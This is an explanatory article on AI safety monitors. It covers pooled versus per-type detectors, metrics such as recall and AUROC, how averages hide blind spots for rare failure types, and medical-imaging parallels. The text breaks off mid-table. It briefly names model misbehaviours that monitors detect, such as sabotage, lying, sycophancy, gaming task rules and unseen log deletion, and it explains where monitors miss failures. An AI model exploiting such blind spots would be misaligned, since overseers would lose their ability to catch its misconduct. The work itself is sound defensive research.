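# One monitor for many kinds of failure: pooled training, blind spots, and when to use separate monitors

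## What a monitor is and what it means to pool failure types

A monitor is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. Companies that run large language models use monitors to detect misuse by people, such as committing fraud or planning a cyberattack, and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as sabotaging a task or lying to a user. Each kind of misuse or misbehaviour is a failure type.

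Developers often train one monitor on examples of many failure types and have it return a single verdict, "bad" or "fine". A monitor built this way may miss the much rarer types even if it catches the common ones. The main alternative is to run several narrower monitors, which can mean more false alarms and more upkeep.

### What a monitor reads

Most monitors read the text of the user's request, the model's reply, or both. Such a monitor is usually a second language model, and it is called a guardrail model if its developers trained it to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, instead uses Claude, the model that just held the conversation, as the monitor. After each reply, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the request was potentially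 harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it.

Models that work as agents also run commands, edit files and call other programs. A monitor for agents therefore needs the record of these steps, called the trajectory. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for such monitors, the monitor receives a task and the model's solution or trajectory, and has to answer "misbehaviour" or "benign".

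A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for every token (a word or piece of a word), rather than its words or actions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability can double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe adds only its own cost because the activations already exist. A probe can also raise an alarm halfway through a reply. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that produces a new score at every token.

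### From a score to an alarm

The simplest probe takes the activations at one token as a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant (w·x + b), and maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until known failures score near 1 and known harmless cases near 0. A long conversation yields thousands of token scores, so the developer also needs a rule that combines them into one score, such as taking their average or maximum.

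A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Different organizations can produce the score and set the threshold. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes how the social network Bluesky sends each posted image to a commercial classifier, which returns 128 scores. Bluesky's rule engine then applies fixed thresholds to the scores and attaches labels to the post.

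Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases. One way to choose a threshold is to minimize a weighted sum of false alarms and misses. Kramár and colleagues did this, giving the most weight to false alarms on traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. The other way is to set a false-alarm budget, the highest total false-alarm rate the operator can accept, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used a 5% budget when comparing its classifier of chat logs with other models.

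### What the usual measures count

Suppose that a monitor examines 100 failures and 1,000 harmless cases, with this result:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures caught, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%, and it depends on what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the burden on operators depends on false alarms per task, while researchers often count them per row of data. If a harmless task has ten independent chances to trigger a false alarm, each with a 5% probability, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

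Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 130, or 62%. F1 combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the sum of that number, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 160/(160 + 50 + 20), or 70%. Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, F1 depends on how many harmless cases the test contains. With 10,000 of them and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would raise 500 false alarms and its F1 would fall to 24%, even though it would still distinguish failures from harmless cases equally well.

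AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe action at the threshold set for a 5% budget.

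When failures fall into several types, the evaluator has to decide how to average over them. A micro average counts every example equally, and a macro average counts every type equally. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example with three classes of 50, 30 and 20 cases, of which a classifier gets 45, 25 and 10 right. Micro recall is 80 of 100, or 80%. Macro recall is the mean of the three class recalls (90%, 83.3% and 50%), or 74.4%. The same choice arises for F1. According to *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), common labels dominate micro F1, while macro F1 gives rare labels disproportionate weight.

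Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which cases were real failures, and often nobody knows for certain. Ovalle and colleagues took their training labels from a jury of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Zhang and colleagues measured their method against the flags of a stronger classifier, so a failure that neither flagged would not count as a miss.

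### Why developers pool failure types

Labeling a conversation as unsafe takes less work than also labeling the type of failure. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found this when they built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations sorted into 15 unsafe categories. They had three language models label every conversation and accepted a label only when all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, and the other 12,327 went to human annotators. Some of the disagreements were probably about the verdict, but the categories are also hard to assign, since 35% of the unsafe conversations belonged to more than one.

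Rare types also have few training examples. Among the 10,647 GuardZoo conversations with exactly one unsafe category, 2,259 concerned hate speech, discrimination and harassment, and 70 concerned child abuse. A developer with 70 examples may reasonably prefer to add them to a large pool, so that the model can reuse what it learns from the other types.

A developer who merges existing datasets without relabelling them also ends up with a pooled training set more or less by default, because the label such datasets have in common is the verdict of safe or unsafe. The nine datasets that Mo and colleagues drew on gave similar violations different names, and some recorded only the verdict. Even the verdicts do not quite match. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check public test sets against the team's own safety policy, and removed the 16% of items whose original label both models found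 to conflict with that policy.

### Data, outputs and thresholds

A monitoring system can pool failure types in its training data, its output or its threshold, and it may pool one of these while keeping the others separate. Ovalle and colleagues pooled the training data for their classifier, Iris Content Guard, by training one model on 14 harm categories together, but the model returns a separate score for each category. Users can pool the threshold by comparing the highest score with one common threshold, or they can set a different threshold for each category. A common threshold is simpler, but it treats a score of 0.5 for fraud as just as good a reason for an alarm as a score of 0.5 for child abuse.

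Some systems offer both kinds of output. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns one overall flag as well as flags and scores for 13 categories. A monitor can also pool its output without pooling any training data. The monitors that Yang and colleagues tested gave one verdict covering safety violations, sycophancy and gaming a task's rules, and most were general-purpose language models that followed a prompt.

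Separate outputs create a problem when the data come from many sources. A conversation labelled "fraud" may also involve other illegal activity that nobody recorded. Ovalle and colleagues argue that treating every missing label as a "no" would penalise categories that often occur together and swamp the rare ones with negative examples. They therefore left most of the missing labels on harmful conversations out of training.

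### The designs to compare

Five designs recur in the research:

- A pooled monitor learns from a mixture of failure types and returns a single score. It has one threshold, and its alarm carries no information about the type.
- One model with an output per type also learns from the whole mixture, but returns a separate score for each type. The types share nearly all of the model and differ only in the last step.
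- A bank of typed monitors consists of several monitors, each trained or instructed for one failure type or a narrow group of types. All of them examine every input, and the bank raises an alarm if any one of them fires.
- A router with experts puts another model in front of the typed monitors to decide which of them should examine an input. The others do not run, which saves computing but leaves a failure undetected if the router sends it to the wrong place.
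- A detector of anything abnormal learns what harmless cases look like and scores how far an input departs from them. It needs no examples of failures, and so no list of types.

How narrow a typed monitor is depends on how its developers define the failure type. The probe of Alfano and colleagues covers only cyber misuse, but its training data include many attack techniques, from deploying worms to stealing credentials, so within cybersecurity it is a pooled monitor. The system of Mo and colleagues has a router and five experts, one of which handles weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, animal abuse and child abuse. Narrower monitors can also run beside a general one. In its guide for developers, OpenAI warns against sending suspected child sexual abuse material to the general moderation model and refers approved organisations to a dedicated image classifier. OpenAI (2026) published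 a model card for that classifier in November.

### The type is unknown when an input arrives

Using a separate model for each group is an old idea in machine learning, and it is easier when the group is known. A hospital that records each patient's age can train one model for children and one for adults, and always knows which to use. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) works out the theory for traits such as gender or race. Each input x contains its group g(x), and the system applies that group's classifier. In the paper's extreme example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. The most accurate single linear classifier that ignores the group is then right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority, while two separate classifiers make no errors.

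Unlike a patient's age, an input's failure type is not known beforehand, because detecting fraud or sabotage is the monitor's job. Age also divides all patients into groups, sick and healthy alike, whereas most inputs are harmless and have no failure type, so every type-specific monitor faces the same harmless inputs. An operator who wants separate monitors must either run all of them on every input, and accept false alarms from each, or use a router to guess the type first. Some traits are visible beforehand, such as whether an input is a request or a response, or an image or text. Iris Content Guard uses separate outputs for requests and responses.

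To compare the designs, suppose 1,000 failures arrive among 99,000 harmless inputs. Of the failures, 900 are type A (90%), 90 are type B (9%) and 10 are type C (1%). The operator has a false-alarm budget of 1% of harmless inputs, which allows 990 false alarms. The share of type C is plausible, since child abuse accounted for 0.66% of the single-category unsafe conversations in GuardZoo.

A pooled monitor trains on all 1,000 failures under the single label "bad", and can use the whole budget of 990 false alarms with one threshold. A monitor for type C alone would have only ten failures to learn from, and in a bank it would have to share the 990 false alarms with the monitors for A and B. If the same 1,000 failures were used as a test set, catching one more type C failure would raise micro recall by 0.1 percentage points and macro recall by 3.3. A monitor that missed all ten could still reach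 a micro recall of 99%.

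## What counts as a blind spot, and how averages hide it

A monitor has a blind spot for a failure type if it catches fewer than half of the failures of that type at the false-alarm rate the operator uses, even though its training data or instructions cover the type and its inputs contain enough information to detect it.

Researchers in computer vision use a looser definition. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which a classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest. This definition is useful when searching for weaknesses, but it also covers images that no classifier could get right, and groups on which the classifier does well but slightly less well than elsewhere.

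### Three other reasons for low recall

A monitor may miss a type of failure because its training data contains no examples of it. For instance, if developers trained a monitor only on fraud and hate speech, it may miss sabotage. The developers then need to collect examples of sabotage.

A type of failure may also be undetectable from what the monitor reads. A monitor that reads only a model's final reply cannot detect that the model deleted a log file along the way. Radiologists have the same problem with some hip fractures. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Identification and Evaluation of Bone Fractures* reports that 3–10% of patients whose X-rays look negative have a hip fracture that only a CT or MRI scan will show. Detecting such cases requires a different input, because more training on the same input will not help.

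Finally, people may disagree about what the label covers. If an evaluator counts flattery as deception and the monitor's developers do not, some of the "misses" are correct under the developers' policy. The two sides have to agree on a definition and relabel the test cases before the recall figure means much.

### The matched-detector test

A matched detector is a second detector that resembles the monitor in everything except that it learns only one failure type. The test has four steps:

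1. Check that the monitor's training data include the type, and that independent labellers agree on the test cases.
2. Train a detector of the same kind and size on the same inputs, using failures of this type and the same harmless cases.
3. Set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless cases.
4. Compare recall on failures of this type that neither detector has seen.

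Suppose the pooled monitor catches 10% of type C failures at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the matched detector catches 75%, the inputs contain the signal and the monitor has a blind spot. If the matched detector catches 12%, either the inputs contain too little signal or the detector had too few examples to learn from. The 12% result doesn't rule out a blind spot, because a larger detector or one trained on more data might still succeed.

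The comparison must use equal false-alarm rates because any monitor can raise its recall by lowering its threshold. A large difference in recall still does not prove that the operator should install the matched detector, because the test gives that detector the whole false-alarm budget, which it would have to share with the other detectors in a bank. Researchers have made such comparisons with probes for different forms of deception.

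| Cause of low recall | Type in training data? | Labellers agree? | Matched detector | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Yes | Yes | Catches most | Change the training or the design |
| Absent type | No | Yes | Catches most | Collect examples |
| Undetectable type | Yes or no | Yes | Also misses most | Give the monitor other inputs |
| Disputed label | Yes or no | No | Depends on whose labels it learns | Settle the definition |

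### The arithmetic of averages

Pooled recall is the sum of the recalls on each type, weighted by each type's share of the failures:

pooled recall = (share of A × recall on A) + (share of B × recall on B) + (share of C × recall on C)

Suppose the monitor catches 97% of type A, 80% of type B and 10% of type C failures in the earlier mixture of 90% A, 9% B and 1% C. Pooled recall is 87.3% + 7.2% + 0.1% = 94.6%. If the monitor catches no type C failures at all, pooled recall only falls to 94.5%. In a test with 1,000 failures, that drop of 0.1 percentage points is a single failure, and pooled recall would already vary by about 0.7 points from one random test set to the next.

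Pooled recall can rise even when a monitor stops catching one type of failure. If an update raises recall on A from 97% to 97.2% and reduces recall on C from 10% to zero, pooled recall rises from 94.6% to 94.7%. The same update lowers the macro average from 62.3% to 59%. A monitor with 94.6% pooled recall misses 5.4% of failures, so it could be missing every failure of any one type that makes up 5.4% or less of the total.

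AUROC behaves the same way. It compares random failures with random harmless cases, and each type appears among those failures in proportion to its share. So if every type is compared with the same harmless cases, pooled AUROC is the average of the per-type AUROCs, weighted by share. With AUROCs of 0.99 on A, 0.95 on B and 0.60 on C, the pooled AUROC is 0.983. If the monitor guessed at random on C, the pooled AUROC would be 0.982.

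The formula fails if the evaluator compares each type with its own set of harmless cases. An evaluator can also calculate a pooled monitor's recall on type C, but not its precision or F1 on type C, because the monitor's false alarms don't belong to any type.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* concludes that developers should evaluate each relevant subset separately. To do so, they need a record of which subset each case belongs to, which many sets of failures for training monitors lack.

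### How many cases a test needs

Measuring recall separately for a rare failure type is of little use with only a handful of cases. If a monitor misses a share m of a type's failures, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 10%, this chance is 5.2% with 28 cases and 4.7% with 29. An evaluator who sees no misses in 29 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. If the monitor misses one case, the evaluator needs 46 cases to say the same.

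Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. If none of n patients has had it, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. By this rule, if a monitor caught all 70 of the single-category child abuse conversations in GuardZoo, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 4%, but using all 70 as test cases would leave none for training. With ten cases and no misses, the sample is too small for the shortcut, and the exact limit is 26%.

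If type C makes up 1% of failures, a random sample of about 2,900 failures will contain 29 of type C on average. About half of such samples will contain fewer than 29, and an evaluator needs roughly 3,800 failures to be 95% sure of getting at least 29. Failures are also rare. If they make up 1% of all inputs, an evaluator has to review about 290,000 randomly chosen inputs to find 2,900 failures.

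Estimating recall to within a few points takes more cases than ruling out a high miss rate. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a formula by Buderer for the required sample:

n = z² × S × (1 − S) / (L² × prevalence)

S is the expected recall, L is the margin of error on either side, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 138 cases of the type. If the type makes up 1% of failures, the evaluator needs about 13,800 failures to get that many cases.

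Medical test makers have met this problem. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) evaluated a single test for many infections. Its protocol set the sample size with Buderer's formula and an average prevalence of 10%, which did not guarantee enough positive samples for each of the rarer infections, so the plan was to add archived and artificially prepared samples for those. An evaluator of monitors can likewise collect or construct extra type C failures to estimate recall on type C from far fewer cases. Constructed failures may be easier to detect than real ones, however, and the evaluator has to weight each type by its original share when calculating pooled recall.

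### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The best-known evidence that averages conceal weak subgroups comes from radiology. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and medically distinct diseases. They use "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of this kind, which can affect both a model's performance and the figures that developers report for it. They describe three ways of measuring the effect:

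- In schema completion, experts list the subgroups in advance and label every test case accordingly. This gives a figure for each subgroup, but it takes a lot of work and misses any subgroup the experts did not think of.
- In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns and then labels only the subgroups that look suspicious. This takes less work and can turn up surprises, but the expert may overlook a pattern, especially a rare one.
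- In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar cases and reports groups with many errors. A person still has to interpret the groups, and the program can find only subgroups that are separate in the features it uses.

The researchers first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. They trained a classifier on the broad labels alone and measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below that of its broad class. When they assigned the subclass labels at random within each broad class, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance did not explain most of the differences.

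They then removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broad class, marine mammals, fell only from 69% to 65%. When they gave 25% of the mountain pictures random labels, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 points on their broad class.

The medical results come from three sets of X-rays:

| X-rays and class | Subgroup | Share of class | Measure | Subgroup | Whole class |
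|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, hip fracture | Cervical fractures | 13% | Recall | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Adelaide, hip fracture | Subtle fractures | 6% | Recall | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| MURA, abnormal bone or joint | Metalwork | 11% | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| MURA, abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CXR-14, pneumothorax | With chest drain | 80% | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.87 |
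| CXR-14, pneumothorax | Without chest drain | 20% | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The hip model had an overall AUROC of 0.994, and its two weak subgroups were found only because a radiologist had labelled the location and severity of all 643 fractures. A subgroup with 90% recall is not a blind spot, although its 10% miss rate is about five times the overall rate. Recall was 0.957 for a third location, subtrochanteric fractures, but with only 29 cases the difference from overall recall was not statistically significant.

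In MURA, the model did best on metal implants, the rarest of the three subgroups that the radiologist labelled, and worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common. Implants had only an 11% share, but they stand out on an X-ray. Part of the weakness on degenerative disease comes from disagreement over labels. The original labels, which came from radiologists' routine work, marked only 60% of the joints with degenerative disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter for treatment. A model that calls such a joint normal may just be following its training labels.

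The chest X-ray result worried the researchers most. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. It can be life-threatening, and doctors usually treat it by inserting a drain. CXR-14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist auditing a model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled drains throughout the test set and found that the model did much better on patients who had already been treated than on those who still needed treatment. Precision was also lower without a drain, at 60% compared with 90% with one.

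The three AUROCs are not quite consistent. With drains in 80% of cases, 0.94 and 0.77 should average 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87, possibly because the team compared each subgroup with its own set of X-rays without pneumothorax. In that case, the averaging formula does not apply.

The gap also doesn't prove a blind spot. At a threshold that flagged half of all patients without the condition, the model caught 85% of pneumothoraces without drains and 99% of those with them, but the paper gives no recall for a stricter, more realistic threshold. There is some evidence that a model can detect pneumothoraces without relying on drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) describes two detectors whose developers excluded all images with drains, and both had an AUROC above 0.94. But they used different X-rays, so they are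 only a rough substitute for a matched detector.

Subgroups can also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which one is causing the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examined a model that classified patches of mammograms. The model missed abnormalities more often when they were architectural distortions, which are disturbances in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Breast density was not significantly linked to misses, but it did affect false alarms.

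### A commercial system without the gap

A pooled system need not have this weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial chest X-ray system trained to report 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test studies. AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on patients without drains. For tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind in which pressure pushes the heart and windpipe aside, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 on patients without drains.

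In monitoring terms, this is one model with an output for each type of failure, and its results favour pooling the training data as long as the labels are detailed. Another result from Seah and colleagues hints at the same conclusion. Performance fell most on patients who were not upright, from 0.981 to 0.968 for simple pneumothorax, and this was the only subgroup they examined that was not among the 124 findings. But they note that a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

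The study did not include a version of the system trained without the extra labels, so it cannot show that the labels made the difference. It had only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces without drains, and the test cases came from the same population as the training data. Annalise.ai, which sells the system, funded the study. Nine of the 11 authors worked for the company, and Oakden-Rayner was one of the two who did not.

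### What automatic discovery can find

Schema completion and error auditing both need a person to recognise the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, a simple automatic method that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar features. They clustered the cases in each class by the model's internal features, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, and a person looking at the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed in MURA, where degenerative disease was the subgroup where the model performed worst but made up similar shares of the high-error group (12%) and the low-error group (8%).

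Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used Domino, a newer method that groups images by the tested classifier's predictions and by features from a separate general-purpose image model. In a controlled test, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each more common on images with the disease, and treated only one as known. Comparing images with and without the known mark revealed only part of the difference in accuracy between subgroups. Domino had no information about either mark, but it found groups whose accuracies matched those of the true subgroups.

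They then applied Domino to unaltered images. Among chest X-rays, it found groups on which a classifier for enlarged hearts was less than 60% accurate, while most groups were around 90%. Sorting patients by recorded traits such as sex and age revealed no such groups. Among skin lesions, Domino found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was only 5%, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the benign ones. Because the group is mostly false alarms, a search for blind spots would have to look at missed failures separately. The group may also look more remarkable than it is, because Domino uses the classifier's predictions to form groups. It can therefore gather lesions that the classifier called malignant, and most such calls are wrong when malignant lesions are very rare.

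Plumb and colleagues tested how many blindspots such methods miss by training classifiers with planted blindspots and running four discovery methods on them. The methods found between 43% and 88% of the blindspots on simple synthetic images, but only between 9% and 48% on real photographs, even with a more lenient standard for success. All four did worse when a classifier had several blindspots, and they often merged separate ones. Most also did worse on rarer blindspots, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for a type that makes up 1% of failures.

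Extra information about each case can help find a weak subgroup. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted a weakness on chest X-rays taken from the side, a rare kind. On average, 62% of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the weak subgroup when the method used only the images, and 91% did when it used only the technical data stored with them, which recorded the viewing angle. When the planted weakness came from wrong labels, only three of the seven versions of the method beat a simple check of all misclassified images. These test sets also made the weak subgroup easier to find, since 20% of the cases belonged to it.

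People still have to describe the groups before anyone can act on them, and they often get the descriptions wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of images to 15 computer science students, who wrote down where they thought the model failed. The researchers then tested each description on new images that matched it, and counted it as correct if accuracy there was at least 20 percentage points lower. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% with randomly selected errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Discovery methods look for errors, so they may return only the one in ten pictures of zebras with people that the model gets wrong, and a viewer concludes that the model fails on all such pictures.

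A description can also be too broad and hide several distinct failures, so *CB-SLICE* (2026), another discovery method, is designed to find narrow groups. In its example, a classifier's errors on blond men include separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks. Similarly, a monitor may have acceptable recall on one type of failure but miss a narrower type within it.

All these methods require cases with known correct labels. If both the monitor and the labellers missed a failure, it appears in the data as a harmless case that the monitor got right, and clustering won't reveal it. Clustering also can't distinguish a blind spot from an undetectable type of failure, so each group it finds still needs the matched-detector test.

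Searching through many possible groups also turns up chance differences. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by shuffling the group labels to see how large a difference chance alone produces, then checking the surviving patterns on separate data. With these checks, small audits miss real differences. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, the method confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in less than 10% of runs. In the two easier set-ups, the difference had to reach about 36 points before the method confirmed it 80% of the time. The gap between 97% recall on type A and 10% on type C is much larger, but a small audit could still miss it, because type C accounts for only one failure in a hundred, whereas the weak group made up half of the examples in the simulations.

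## How training on a mixture can neglect a rare type

A pooled monitor can end up with a blind spot for a rare failure type in four ways:

- **Average loss.** Training usually minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all examples. A type that makes up 1% of failures has little influence on that average.
- **Too simple a detector.** A linear probe measures a single direction in a model's activations, so it misses types that show up in other directions.
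- **Few examples.** A developer may have too few failures of the rare type for any detector to learn what they have in common.
- **Conflict.** The pattern that indicates a common type may point away from a rare one, so that learning the first makes detection of the second worse.

These causes need different remedies, and a small example makes it possible to calculate the effect of each.

### Three types in three directions

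Suppose a monitor receives three measurements of each input, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and failures follow the earlier mixture of 90% type A, 9% type B and 1% type C. For harmless inputs, each measurement independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Failures follow the same distribution, except that the mean is 4 on x₁ for type A, on x₂ for type B and on x₃ for type C. The operator accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

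A detector that used only x₃, with a threshold of 2.33 so that it flags 1% of harmless inputs, would catch 95% of type C failures. Detectors that used only x₁ for type A or only x₂ for type B would do equally well, so the inputs contain enough signal to detect all three types at this rate.

A difference-of-means probe is one of the simplest pooled monitors. It subtracts the average harmless input from the average failure and uses the result as its direction. Here the average failure is (3.6, 0.36, 0.04), because each type contributes in proportion to its share. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.995, 0.099, 0.011), and the score is

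0.995x₁ + 0.099x₂ + 0.011x₃

Harmless scores again follow a standard normal distribution, so the threshold is 2.33. The average score is 3.98 for type A, 0.40 for B and 0.04 for C. The probe therefore catches 95% of A, 3% of B and 1% of C, so it flags type C failures about as often as harmless inputs. Its pooled recall is still 86%. Even the linear detector with the highest possible pooled recall catches barely more than 1% of B and C.

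The best possible pooled detector uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is among failures than among harmless cases. For a given false-alarm rate, no other detector has higher pooled recall. For a single measurement, moving the mean from 0 to 4 changes the probability density by a factor of e^(4x−8), so the ratio for the mixture is

L(x) = 0.9e^(4x₁−8) + 0.09e^(4x₂−8) + 0.01e^(4x₃−8)

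One large term is enough to raise an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector raises one roughly when x₁ exceeds 2.4, x₂ exceeds 3.0 or x₃ exceeds 3.5. It catches 95% of A, 85% of B and 69% of C.

The limits differ because the shares do. About 0.83% of harmless inputs exceed the limit on x₁, 0.15% the limit on x₂ and 0.02% the limit on x₃, so type A gets most of the false-alarm budget. A developer who wanted to treat the types equally could replace the three shares in the formula with one-third each, or do the same when calculating the average failure for the linear probe. This gives four detectors, all with a 1% false-alarm rate:

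| Detector | Weight of types | A | B | C | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | By share | 95% | 3% | 1% | 86% |
| Linear probe | Equal | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Likelihood ratio | By share | 95% | 85% | 69% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio | Equal | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Most of the neglect in this example comes from the linear probe's lack of capacity. Replacing the probe with the likelihood ratio, without changing the weights, raises recall on C from 1% to 69% and barely lowers recall on A. The choice of objective accounts for the remaining gap between 69% and 90%, and correcting it lowers recall on A by about 5 points. If the developer corrects the objective but keeps the linear probe, recall on A falls by 46 points and recall on every type ends up just below 50%.

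The likelihood ratio is an ideal because it requires knowing the exact distribution of every type. A neural network that has to learn the distributions from ten type C failures would do worse.

### Types that share a direction, or oppose each other

The problem disappears if all three types raise the same measurement by 4. The average failure then points along that measurement's axis regardless of each type's share of the mixture, and the linear probe catches 95% of every type.

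Intermediate cases depend on the angle between the types. If a probe points along type A's direction and type C's shift lies at an angle θ to it, recall on C is

Φ(4 cos θ − 2.33)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Recall is 87% at 30 degrees, 69% at 45 and 37% at 60. It falls below half, and so becomes a blind spot, at about 54 degrees. Rarity alone therefore does not make a type hard for a pooled probe to catch.

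If type C lowers x₁ by 4 instead, the two types need opposite weights on x₁. The probe gives type C failures lower scores than harmless inputs and catches almost none of them, and adding type A examples reinforces the weight that is wrong for C. A more flexible detector can still catch both types by flagging values of x₁ far from zero in either direction.

### Too few examples to learn from

With three measurements, ten examples are enough to find type C's direction. Language models have thousands of activations per token, and the average of a few examples then contains a lot of random error. Suppose there are 4,000 measurements, each still with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer trains a separate difference-of-means probe for one type. The true shift contributes 4² = 16 to the squared length of the estimated direction, while random error contributes about 4,000/n, where n is the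 number of failures in training. With plenty of harmless examples, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is about

Φ(16/√(16 + 4,000/n) − 2.33)

This gives recall of 89% for type A with 900 examples, 39% for type B with 90, and 6% for type C with ten. Recall on C is low even though its probe has the whole false-alarm budget and no other type competes for its direction, so separate training cannot solve this problem. If the three types share a direction, a pooled probe can learn it from all 1,000 failures and catch 89% of each type, up from 6% for C. If the types have separate directions, pooling lowers recall on C from 6% to about 1%.

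Researchers noticed the weakness on rare cases long before deep learning. In *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) studied programs that learn a concept as a list of alternative rules, called disjuncts. A disjunct's size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. Small disjuncts have much higher error rates than large ones. In an extreme case that Weiss and Hirsh found in the Vote dataset, the smallest disjuncts together covered 20% of the correctly classified test examples but more than 90% of the errors, according to the research summary *Small Disjuncts*.

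A small disjunct is part of what a program has learned, and it may not correspond to a rare type in the world. The program may form one because it has found a real rare type, or because a few examples have wrong labels. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* lists wrong labels, noisy measurements, missing measurements and the size of the training set as reasons why rare cases produce more errors. Ten mislabelled conversations would barely affect what a monitor learns about 900 type A failures, but there would be as many of them as there are type C failures.

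### When the objective alone is to blame

The Gaussian example mainly shows a lack of capacity. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, constructed a case in which a linear detector could handle every group and ordinary training still picks the wrong one. They consider two classes, here called failures and harmless cases, and each class has a common and a rare group:

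| Group | Share of its class | Centre |
|---|---|---|
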